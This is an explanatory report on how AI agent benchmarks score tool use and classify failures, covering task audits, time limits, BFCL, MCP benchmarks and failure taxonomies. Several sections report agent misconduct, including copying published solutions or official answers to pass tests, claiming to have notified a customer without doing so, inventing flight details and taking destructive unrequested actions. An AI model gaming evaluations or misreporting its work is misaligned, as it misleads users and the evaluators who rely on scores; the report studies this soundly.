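In the audit, one AI agent gathered the task files, earlier trajectories and user reports for each task. Another looked for defects and proposed a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The benchmark's maintainers then decided which repairs to accept. They repaired 28 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

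| Kind of defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | The tests required a database file to remain identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this |
| Task drift | 12 | A software package, website or online service changed after release |
| Environment problems | 8 | The memory limit was too low for the reference solution |

A disagreement between instructions and tests is hard to find by reading either alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), another study of automated audits, notes that each component can look reasonable in isolation. In that study, rerunning the reference solution was the most dependable check for task drift, because cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted.

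Buchanan and colleagues then tested 19 agents on both versions. Scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places, but the overall order was similar. The rank correlation was 0.958 (95% confidence interval: 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard and these agents still could not complete them.

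Five tasks account for about 63% of the total movement on the repaired tasks. On these, the tests had often rejected valid solutions. On one, which asked for a single file that works in both C and Python, the average completion rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. Some repairs lowered scores. On a typesetting task, a faulty environment had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, and the rate fell from 53% to 37% once this was fixed. Adding up the average changes on all 28 tasks and dividing by 89 gives a net gain of about four points. The repairs therefore affect close comparisons and absolute scores more than the broad ranking.

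Repairing a task means choosing what it should test. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier corrected 11 of the same tasks, usually by adding the tests' hidden requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating the requirement can give away part of the answer. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent not to open images or PDFs with a particular tool. The note could prevent tool-use failures in one harness, but it makes the tasks less comparable across harnesses, and version 2.1 leaves it out.

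The audit also made errors. Measured against the final repairs, its precision was 57.1% and its recall 71.4%, equivalent to flagging 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 repaired. These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy, because its findings helped determine the repairs. In a separate test on 34 tasks from another collection, the audit flagged 14. People confirmed 12 of these but also found defects it had missed. Such an audit is a good way to choose tasks for human review, but tasks it doesn't flag may still have defects.

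### Missing runs and time limits

Repairing the tasks doesn't deal with runs that break for other reasons. To study how agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong result or an agent timeout. They excluded the rest, roughly 27% of all runs, as infrastructure failures, such as provider interruptions, authentication errors and crashed containers. If an agent lost 27% of its runs this way and completed 60% of those that were scored, its completion rate over all planned runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. The 27% covers all agents together, so it doesn't show whether some lost more runs than others.

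Time limits had a large effect too. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark ended in a timeout, and the share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. When the researchers extended the limit to 32 times its normal length, most of this gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

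The longer runs suggest that speed explains most of the difference. An evaluator who saw only the original scores might have concluded that Terminus-2 had worse tools, or that the model struggled to use them. Speed is still an advantage for anyone waiting for the result, but the finding gives evaluators a reason to rerun timed-out tasks with a longer limit before they classify the failures, and to publish the limit with the score.

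### Corrupt success

Some audits accept that the final state is right and ask whether the agent reached it properly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that passes although the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer. They tested three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four runs per task. A language model, GPT-5, then read each conversation along with the policy and the expected result. A run counted as a clean success only if

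U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆ = 1

where U is 1 if the benchmark passes the run, and each I is 1 if the agent meets one further condition. Four conditions concern procedure. The agent must follow the policy, describe the policy accurately, report data faithfully, and make only claims about its actions that match what it did. The other two require it to respect the customer's wishes and answer every direct question.

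| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: all successes | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: clean successes | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Retail: corrupt share of successes | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Airline: all successes | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: clean successes | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Airline: corrupt share of successes | 27% | 38% | 78% |

Mistral scores higher than Kimi on retail tasks by the ordinary measure, but lower when only clean successes count. Consistency also falls sharply, with GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks dropping from 58% to 24%, and no model scores above 24%.

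The violations differed between models. Mistral invented flight details and made arithmetic errors in refunds. GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry out an action the customer had confirmed, then never made the tool call. Many of these mistakes involve tools, but a count of tool-use failures would omit them all because the runs were scored as passes. A stricter grader would change both that count and the completion rate.

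Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that the flagged runs contained violations. It doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, and GPT-5's lower share could be partly because it judged its own work leniently.

A larger worry is that the benchmark itself may cause some violations. When an answer key requires an action that the policy forbids, as in some of the tasks that Princeton rejected, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Cao and colleagues themselves found tasks that left out legitimate solutions, checks that contradicted one another, and conversations that the simulated customer ended before the agent could act, which sometimes produced an accidental pass. Their formula treats all violations as equally serious, so a small misstatement about the rules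 disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. The shares are best read as how often any violation was detected, not how often harmful ones occurred. Newer models may do better.

### What the leaderboard's logs contained

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, costing about $40,000 in total. Their most detailed inspection covers 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). A language model searched these trajectories for six kinds of behaviour, and the researchers checked a sample of its findings by hand.

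On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call, including the runs that succeeded, so an error in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. Runs in which the agent corrected an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, but errors may also be easier to correct on easier tasks.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing software package. Some of these barriers are tool faults and others are setup defects. They may have caused fewer than 40% of the failures, since an agent can work around a missing package and then fail for another reason. Still, a labeller who assumes that the tools worked will probably blame agents too often.

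The logs also showed that some scores were too low and others too high. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and some models withheld correct answers because they weren't sure they had enough evidence. In eight cases on the same benchmark, agents found the official answer online instead of working it out. A τ-bench harness from the benchmark's official code included test tasks among the examples it gave to the model. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded that harness from their analysis.

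### Passing without the intended ability

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for passes that agents had obtained by a shortcut. They call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. The protocol includes the task, the grader, and everything the agent can read, change or learn during the run.

They call a score misleading only if they have evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. They don't count cases where an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it. They make an exception for faulty graders, which can produce a misleading score even if the agent did nothing strategic. For example, a grader might give full marks to an empty submission.

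The audit covered 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks, and the share with a supported finding ranged from 0% to 67%. The highest share came from Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. The audit of that benchmark covered only the 494 passing runs out of 960 attempts, and 331 of those runs had a supported finding. AutoLab followed with 24 of 36. Five of the other samples contained only trajectories the researchers had already picked out as suspicious, so their rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole. An average over all 2,385 trajectories would mean little, because Frontier Science accounts for about three-quarters of those with a supported finding.

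To measure the effect on scores, Shao and colleagues calculate

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. They could make this comparison in only five cases, and G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Frontier Science it was 0.45. These are large effects, but the cases include a constructed test and examples from another benchmark's developers, so they show how bad a shortcut can be and not how bad it usually is.

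The researchers also compared their AI judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science trajectories. Its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.76, so few of its flags were wrong, but it missed about a quarter of the copied solutions. The true share could well be higher than 67%.

For many users, finding a published answer is what a good research assistant should do, and an agent that does so may have used its search tool perfectly. The score is misleading only if someone presents it as evidence that the agent can derive the answer itself. A benchmark's designers can avoid disputes over whether such runs should count by stating which ability they want to measure and blocking routes that don't require it.

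### From wrong scores to causes of failure

Audits can show that a score is wrong, and sometimes by how much, but they usually can't explain why an agent failed a task that was sound and correctly graded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats these questions separately. Its auditors classified each of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures as an agent failure, a grader error, a broken task or a case with too little evidence. They then looked for causes only in the agent failures.

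This order keeps grading errors out of the counts of tool-use and reasoning failures. But auditing only failed runs can only raise the completion rate. Suppose the grader passed 120 of Agent A's 190 scored runs, and an auditor reads the 70 failed runs and finds that eight should have passed. The completion rate rises from 63.2% to 67.4%. If six of the 120 passes were also wrong, the correct rate would be 64.2%, so checking only the failures would have made the score less accurate.

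Agent A would still have 62 genuine failures, and correcting the score doesn't divide them between tool use and reasoning.

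## Tests of tool calling on its own

An evaluator can measure tool use by checking the calls a model writes, instead of looking for mistakes in failed runs. The simplest tests end after one reply and have no environment for the agent to change.

Mohammadi and colleagues break a tool call into several decisions. The model must decide whether to call a tool, choose one, work out which arguments it takes and fill in their values. If a task needs several calls, the model must also put them in a workable order.

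### Whether to call a tool, and which one

Invocation accuracy is the share of requests on which the model correctly decides whether to call a tool. Suppose an evaluator sends the refund agent ten requests. Six need a tool, such as "Was I charged twice?", and four don't, such as "What does a pending charge mean?" The model calls a tool for five of the six and for one of the four. It decides correctly on 5 + 3 = 8 requests, so its invocation accuracy is 80%.

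A model that always called a tool would score 60% on these ten requests, and 90% if nine of them needed a tool. To keep the mix of requests from affecting the score this way, the evaluator can average the model's accuracy on requests that need a tool (5/6) and on requests that don't (3/4), which gives 79%. A model that always calls a tool then scores 50% whatever the mix.

Selection accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks the right tool. Suppose six requests need a tool, and the model calls one for five of them and picks the right one for four. Its selection accuracy is 80% of the calls it made, but 67% of the requests that needed one. The first figure overstates the ability of a model that calls a tool only when the choice is obvious, so a report should state which figure it uses.

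When there are too many tools to list, the agent may have to search for the right one. Evaluators can score the search by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across searches of 1 divided by the right tool's position in the results. If the right tool comes first, second and fourth in three searches, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58.

### Which arguments

For argument names, precision (P) is the share of the names supplied that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the required names that the model supplied. The F1 score combines them:

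F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The refund tool takes a charge and an amount. If the model supplies a charge, an amount and a customer, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. Some services would ignore the extra argument and others would reject the call, so a refund call with this score could succeed or fail.

A call to refund C1 instead of C2 gets an F1 of 1 because both argument names are right. Catching that mistake requires a separate check on the argument values.

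### In what sequence

When a task takes several calls, the evaluator can treat each tool as a node in a graph and each step from one call to the next as an edge. Node F1 measures how closely the agent's tools match those in a reference solution, and edge F1 measures how closely the steps between them match. The reference solution for the refund task calls `list_charges`, `read_charge`, `refund_charge` and then `notify_customer`, so it has four nodes and three edges. The table shows how three other runs score against this reference.

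| Run | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips `read_charge` | 0.86 | 0.40 | Correct |
| Notifies the customer before making the refund | 1.00 | 0.33 | Wrong: the message lacks R42 |
| Reads the order instead of the charge | 0.75 | 0.33 | Correct |

For example, in the run that skips `read_charge`, one of the agent's two edges matches one of the reference's three, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and edge F1 is 0.40.

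The only run that fails the task has the highest node F1. Reading the order is a sound way to confirm the duplicate, yet the agent that did so has the same edge F1 as the failing run. The evaluator can reduce this problem by scoring only the edges the task requires, such as the refund before the notification, or by storing several reference solutions.

### Checking a call's form or running it

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of code, and checks the tree. The method can cover thousands of functions because it doesn't need working versions of them. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a syntax check can miss an invented argument value, and recommend also running the call.

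Suppose the model requests a refund of $49.99 on charge C12, which doesn't exist. The call passes a check of its form because the tool name and argument names are right, and the values are a string and a number, as the tool requires. But when the harness runs the call, the payment service returns an error. Comparing the call with a stored answer would also catch this mistake. However, a call that matches the stored answer can still fail when run, for example because a staff member refunded the correct charge, C2, an hour earlier.

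Running the call doesn't reveal every mistake either. The service will accept a mistaken refund on C1, so the evaluator still has to inspect the resulting records.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The current version of the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) is V4. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark with separate evaluation software, lists these weights for the overall score:

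| Part | Weight | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Web search and memory |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Conversations with tool calls over several turns |
| Live | 10% | Single-turn requests contributed by users |
| Non-live | 10% | Other single-turn requests, with functions in Python, Java and JavaScript |
| Hallucination | 10% | Requests that none of the available functions fits |

The overall V4 score mostly reflects results from longer tasks. The scores for its separate parts are more informative about tool calling, because models do much better on single calls than on conversations.

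*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 single-turn tasks from V4. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) and *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) ran the 800 multi-turn tasks. The table shows some of their results, which are the researchers' own and not official leaderboard entries.

| Model | Tasks | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
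| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-turn | 86.4% | Patel and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Single-turn | 84.5% | Patel and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Single-turn | 81.9% | Patel and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Single-turn | 79.3% | Patel and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Single-turn | 72.2% | Patel and colleagues |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | Multi-turn | 70.1% | Kovalenko and Redchych |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Multi-turn | 64.9% | Kovalenko and Redchych |
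| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Multi-turn | 49.1% | Kovalenko and Redchych |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-turn | 34.0% | Liu and Han |

None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, on the single-turn tests, even allowing for margins of error of about four or five points. The order reverses when the models write their calls as a Python script instead of the usual JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises to 82.8%. GPT-4o's falls to 55.0%, mainly because it wrote the code for a line break where its scripts needed an actual one. A single-turn score therefore depends on the call format as well as how well the model chooses tools and arguments.

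GPT-5.4 is the only model in both sets of tests, and its score falls from 79.3% to 34.0%. Accumulated errors could explain a drop this large. The 200 basic conversations need 5.7 calls on average, and if each call succeeded independently 79.3% of the time, about 27% of conversations would succeed. The comparison is rough because some single-turn tasks also need several calls.

The way BFCL grades conversations also contributes to the drop. After each turn, the checker compares the state of a simulated service with the state the reference calls produce, and checks that the agent has obtained the results those calls return. The user's lines come from a fixed script, so nobody answers if the agent asks a question. An agent that makes no call in a turn where the reference makes one fails the whole conversation. In the basic conversations, 322 of the 734 turns require an action such as deleting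 a file or placing an order, and an agent that asks for confirmation first fails the turn.

Two of the four multi-turn categories include a turn in which the user leaves out a value or the agent lacks a necessary function. The agent should ask for what is missing, but the checker skips that turn. Liu and Han found 223 cases in which the benchmark also has a complete version of the same request, and scored the decision as

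½ × (share of complete requests on which the agent acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

The decision score is the balanced form of invocation accuracy, limited to calls that change the environment. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and did not act on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for a score of 80.7%, the highest of seven models. It ranked sixth by the official score on the same tasks. Six of the seven models have decision scores within five points of each other, so GPT-5.4's lead is uncertain, but the gap between its two ranks is large.

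The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions or refusing. Its official score rose by 13.5 and 16 points in the two categories with missing information, and by 23.5 points on complete versions of the tasks. Its decision score barely changed (+1.1 points, 95% confidence interval −2.5 to 4.8). GPT-5.4's low multi-turn score is therefore partly due to how readily it stops, a trait many users would want in an agent that handles payments.

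The checker also ignores unnecessary calls if they leave the final state unchanged or affect only parts it doesn't compare. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed each conversation and rejected any in which the agent repeated certain changes or took a destructive action that the reference didn't include. They count an action as destructive if it deletes data, moves money, reaches other people or has a physical effect. On the basic conversations, the score of Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model specialised in function calling, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. The four annotators disagreed about some actions, but the small model's score fell by 14.0 to 14.5 points under each of their definitions.

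The official verdicts also contain errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 200 V4 tasks attempted by MiniMax M2.7, and the experts disagreed with 40 of the verdicts. Some failures came from differences in punctuation or in parts of the state unrelated to the request.

### Benchmarks built on the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), programs called servers describe their tools in a standard form, so an agent can use tools from many of them. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests agents on real servers and includes plausible but unsuitable tools in each task. A judge checks which of several required facts appear in the final answer and gives partial credit. The score reflects whether the agent found the information, but not whether its calls were sound.

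Vaghasiya and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 12 of 89 verdicts on MCP-Atlas (13.5%) and 29 of 95 on LiveMCPBench (30.5%), which also uses a language model as judge. The researchers also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup. The completion rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had a 69.4% chance of passing on each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points.

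Both the agent and the grader contribute to this variation. On every run, a language model writes new grading criteria for each task and then judges the agent by them. A difference of a few points between two agents on a single run of LiveMCPBench is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

### OSWorld-MCP's Tool Invocation Rate

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly whether agents use tools when they should. Their 361 tasks involve ordinary desktop software, and at each step the agent can either click and type or call one of the available MCP tools. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes either one tool call or at least four steps with the mouse and keyboard. Reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the tasks substantially more efficient and would not help with the other 111.

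The Tool Invocation Rate is

TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)

where N_t and N_g are the numbers of tasks that do and don't benefit from tools. The number n_t counts tasks in the first group that the agent completed with a tool, and n_g counts tasks in the second group that it completed without one.

With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed about 106 of the 250 tasks that benefit from tools, about 88 of them using a tool. It completed about 50 of the other 111 tasks, about 43 of them without tools. Its rate is therefore (88 + 43)/361, or 36.3%, and its accuracy is 43.3%.

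Every task in the numerator is also a completed task, so the rate can never be higher than accuracy. It can be rewritten as

TIR = accuracy × m

where m is the share of completed tasks in which the agent's use or avoidance of tools matched the reviewers' judgment. Jia and colleagues describe 36.3% as relatively low, but Claude 4 Sonnet could not have scored above 43.3% without completing more tasks. They also report that the rate rises with accuracy, which is partly a consequence of the formula.

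*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on 333 of the tasks, leaving out infeasible ones. The last column of the table shows m, calculated by dividing the rate by accuracy.

| Agent | Accuracy | TIR | m | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.3% | 36.3% | 84% | Jia and colleagues |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.2% | 21.0% | 83% | Jia and colleagues |
| Agent-S2.5 | 49.5% | 35.3% | 71% | Jia and colleagues |
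| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 34.2% | 83% | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.8% | 11.7% | 29% | Hu and colleagues |

Claude 4 Sonnet's rate is 15 points higher than o3's, almost entirely because Claude 4 Sonnet completed more tasks. The rate is more informative for comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3.5, because their accuracy is nearly equal. Qwen3.5 completed about 99 of the 238 tasks that benefit from tools, but called a tool in only about two of them.

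Even m leaves out every failed task. An agent that chose the right tool, called it correctly and then failed at a later step gets no credit for the call. A measure independent of task completion would count how often the agent used tools in each group of tasks, including the tasks it failed.

A low rate isn't necessarily a problem, since the reviewers' labels are about efficiency and an agent can complete these tasks without tools. Hu and colleagues' own model has a rate of only 24.3%, but it completed 46.9% of tasks and took fewer steps on average than any other model they tested.

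The two studies also differ on whether the tools help. Jia and colleagues found that adding tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 40.1% to 43.3%, while Hu and colleagues found that adding them lowered it from 47.7% to 43.5%. The scores with tools are nearly the same, so the results differ mainly in how well the model did without them. The studies used different sets of tasks, which may explain part of this difference. Jia and colleagues also ran all the single models in one shared setup, which they say may have affected some scores.

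### From correct calls to completed tasks

Isolated tests are good for locating mistakes because each score covers a single decision, such as the choice of tool. Identifying the primary error is still harder than judging whether a task succeeded. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests tool calling stage by stage under altered conditions, compared its automatic scorer with human annotators on 140 records. The scorer and the annotators agreed on task success in 90% of comparisons and on the primary error in 81%.

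These tests are much less useful for predicting completion. A score for single calls, like an error rate per call, doesn't measure how often the agent recovers from a failed call, and a test that ends with the call can't detect whether the agent misreads the result.

It is still uncertain how closely call scores and completion rates are related across models. The single-turn and multi-turn BFCL results above share only one model, GPT-5.4, which is not enough to estimate a correlation.

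Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend scoring tool calls, task completion and verification of the outcome separately. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, also measures recovery. When a call fails, the agent can read the error and try again within a limit, and the benchmark records whether the agent completed the task at the first attempt or after a repair. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in the other 19 the benchmark failed a run they would have passed. The tasks may be too easy to separate strong agents, since five of the six models passed more than 80% of them.

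## Studies that classify failed runs from their records

Researchers usually determine why whole tasks failed by classifying the failed runs, since tests of isolated calls can't show this. They list failure types, have people or a language model read each trajectory and assign types to it, and count the labels. The method needs no extra runs, and it can cover thousands of trajectories when a model does the reading.

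The reported frequency of each failure type depends on how researchers separate the types, which mistake they label when a run contains several, and whether they divide by the number of runs or labels. Four studies from 2026 made these choices differently.

### Four schemes

Zhu and colleagues, who ran seven benchmarks through one harness, sort failures into six types. They call three decision-level failures: output that the harness cannot parse, a call to a nonexistent tool or with invalid parameters, and a "reasoning deficit", which is a validly formed action that doesn't fit the goal. The other three, execution-level failures, are running out of steps, overflowing the context and running out of time.

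*Diagnosing with Insights* divides ten types of failure into three groups. Reasoning failures include ignoring an instruction or overlooking information the agent already had. Control-flow failures are stopping too early, continuing after the task is done and repeating steps. Action failures are actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, invalid tool calls and errors while a tool runs.

*SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must search a library of 7,471 tools before calling any. It sorts failures into four types: the agent asks for the wrong kind of tool, the search fails to return a suitable one, the agent misuses a tool it has found, or the task fails for "reasoning/other" causes.

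In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants on a computer with working calendar, notes, reminders and email apps. They sorted failed runs into seven types. The most common was "tool failure", which they defined as a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to one of these apps.

| Scheme | Types | Labels per failed run | A misread tool result | A tool that times out |
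|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 6 | One or more | Reasoning deficit | Timeout, if it ends the run |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | 10 | One, the decisive error | Wrong context (reasoning) | Execution failure (action) |
| Shi, Gao and colleagues | 4 | One, the earliest root cause | Tool use | Reasoning/other |
| Liang and colleagues | 7 | Any number | Probably reconciliation failure | Tool failure, if a write is missing |

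Only one of these schemes counts misreading a result as tool use, although this report's definition of tool-use failure includes it. The last column, "reasoning/other", also includes unavailable servers and crashed sandboxes, so it is not a count of poor reasoning alone.

### One failed refund run

Suppose the agent lists customer K17's two charges but swaps their times. It writes that C1 is the later charge and therefore the duplicate, and it refunds C1. It then saves its message to the customer in a text file instead of sending it, and finishes by reporting that it has notified the customer. The grader finds a refund on the wrong charge and an empty outbox.

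The table gives the labels that the definitions seem to call for.

| Scheme | Likely labels |
|---|---|
| Shi, Gao and colleagues | Tool use |
| Liang and colleagues | Tool failure; reconciliation failure; verification failure; incomplete execution |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reasoning deficit |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Wrong context (reasoning) |

*SING* tells the reader to find the earliest root cause that prevents completion and ignore the symptoms that follow from it. The misread times come first, so the run counts once, as a tool-use failure. The statistics omit the unsent message, even though it would have failed the run by itself. A developer who fixed only the misreading would be surprised to find the task still failing.

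The agent confused two charges, claimed to have sent a notification that it hadn't, and left part of the task undone. The rule in *STAGE-Claw* allows a separate label for each of these failures, so the unsent notification still shows up in the results. But the labels don't show which mistake came first or which one the developer should fix.

If the agent instead reads the times correctly but argues that the earlier of two charges must be the mistaken one, the *SING* label changes from tool use to reasoning. The *STAGE-Claw* label is still "tool failure", because the message is still in a text file. That label records what is missing from the apps at the end of the run, whatever the reason.

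### "Tool failure" in 95.4% of failed runs

Liang and colleagues ran 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, once on each of 40 tasks. All used the OpenClaw harness, with reasoning modes turned off where possible. A program scored the final state of the computer from 0 to 100, and the reported pass rates count scores above 60 as passes. The middle column below gives the published results, and the last column divides each figure by the total for all seven types.

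| Type | Share of failed runs | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Invalid format | 75.0% | 16.8% |
| Trap and reconciliation failure | 69.7% | 15.7% |
| Verification failure | 59.2% | 13.3% |
| Information coverage error | 52.6% | 11.8% |
| Incomplete execution | 49.3% | 11.1% |
| Spurious output | 44.1% | 9.9% |

The average failed run has about 4.5 labels. Zhu and colleagues also allow several labels per run, but they publish percentages of all labels rather than of runs. Calculated their way, the headline figure of 95.4% would be 21.4%.

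Some of the runs behind the figure are clear tool-use failures. In a competitor-tracking task, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good briefing, reconciled conflicting prices and left out a competitor that was only a rumour. But it saved the meetings as a calendar file and the notes as a text document instead of creating entries in the calendar and notes apps.

Another run, by GLM-5, timed out after the agent had read the input files but before it had produced anything. Liang and colleagues describe it as incomplete execution. It also fits their definition of a tool failure because the reminders and notes were missing, although no tool had malfunctioned and the agent had not yet tried to write to one. Under another scheme, the run could count as a timeout or a planning failure.

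The share is higher because the tasks are designed to require changes in several apps, so an agent that fails for almost any reason is likely to leave one of those changes undone. Some passing runs may also lack a write, since an agent can pass with 61 points. Comparing the failed runs with passing runs would therefore help, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend for error counts.

The best evidence on what caused the failures comes from a variant of the benchmark in which agents only had to describe the changes in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6. These gains matter to a developer, but they are much smaller than "tool failure in 95.4% of failed runs" would suggest. Scores should have risen sharply if difficulty in operating the apps had caused most of the failures. The test covers only two models and compares average scores instead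 of pass rates, so it can't be used to work out what share of failures the apps caused.

Shell commands made up 79.8% of the individual calls in these runs, and their most common problem was a mistake in the command or script. For file tools, it was a missing file or path. Every failed call to the app and messaging tools was a runtime error in the tool, and some of these may be tool faults that the agent could not have prevented. The main category includes both such errors and writes that the agent forgot.

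It is also unclear which runs the analysis covers. The published pass rates imply 181 failures among 440 runs, but the seven percentages all fit a total of 152. The researchers may have excluded some failures or used a different threshold for this part of the study. They don't say who or what assigned the labels.

### Counting failures before and after a repair

Giving each failed run a single label makes the totals easier to follow, because every failure is counted exactly once. Shi, Gao and colleagues used such labels to compare their tool search system, SING, with an earlier method, MCP-Zero. SING links tools to goals users might have and lets the agent search again as its needs change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted the 500 MCP-Atlas tasks twice with each method, once searching only the benchmark's own servers and once searching all 779 servers in the library. A language model then assigned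 one cause to each failure.

They also tested the agent without search, giving it the right servers at the start. It passed 65.2% of the tasks and failed 174. The last column below shows how many more tasks it failed with each search method.

| Search method and library | Failed tasks | Retrieval errors | Other failures | Fewer failures with the right servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Zero, benchmark's servers | 273 | 84 | 189 | 99 |
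| SING, benchmark's servers | 252 | 64 | 188 | 78 |
| MCP-Zero, all servers | 329 | 156 | 173 | 155 |
| SING, all servers | 299 | 91 | 208 | 125 |

With all servers, SING produced 65 fewer retrieval errors but only 30 fewer failed tasks, because failures of other kinds rose by 35. Shi, Gao and colleagues explain that more runs reached the later stages, where the agent could still fill in an argument wrongly or misread a result. These real data show the same effect that made Agent A's reasoning failures rise after its tools improved. With only the benchmark's servers, retrieval errors fell by 20 and failed tasks by 21, so there is no sign of the effect. Both comparisons use totals from separate runs, so they can't show what happened to any particular task.

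The last column is a rough check on the labels. If retrieval errors caused those failures, supplying the right servers should remove about as many, and it does. In three of the four rows it removes more, probably because it also means badly worded searches no longer matter and takes away most of the distracting tools. Even so, the match is encouraging, since the researchers report no human check of the labels.

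Retrieval failures are unusually easy to identify because the reader only has to check whether the search returned a suitable tool. In one example, the agent needed data from a Cassandra database, and more than fifteen searches returned only tools for other systems. The tool-use label is harder to interpret because the scheme applies it both to slips and to mistaken beliefs. An agent looking for the first commit to a code project on a certain date called the right tool but gave the project's owner as "a2aproject" instead of "google". As with the wrong charge number in the refund task, the reader can't tell from the record whether the agent made a slip or believed what it wrote.

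### What ends up under "reasoning"

Zhu and colleagues had a language model label each failed run from its trajectory, any runtime error and the grader's explanation. They report results for four models across six benchmarks. Reasoning deficits made up 71.6% of the labels for Qwen3-235B, 52.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 49.2% for GPT-5-mini. For DeepSeek-V3.2, parsing failures (37.8%) were more common than reasoning deficits (31.8%). Invalid tool calls accounted for only 12.9% of the labels for GPT-5-mini and 13.6% for Qwen3-235B.

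GPT-5-mini may have more problems with tools than its labels suggest, because its reasoning deficits include every call with a valid form but the wrong content, such as a refund on C1 after a misread time. Under the definition used here, tool-use failures could make up between 13% and 62% of its labels, depending on how many of the reasoning deficits began with a misread result or a wrong value. Another 32.4% of its labels record only that it ran out of steps, which could have almost any cause. That share would also change with the step limit.

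DeepSeek-V3.2's parsing failures are more useful to a developer because they suggest a problem in how the model and harness interact. The failures may come from the shared harness's rule that an agent must give its final answer through a special tool call, since the harness treats a plain-text answer as an invalid step. Trying another answer format would show whether this rule explains the failures.

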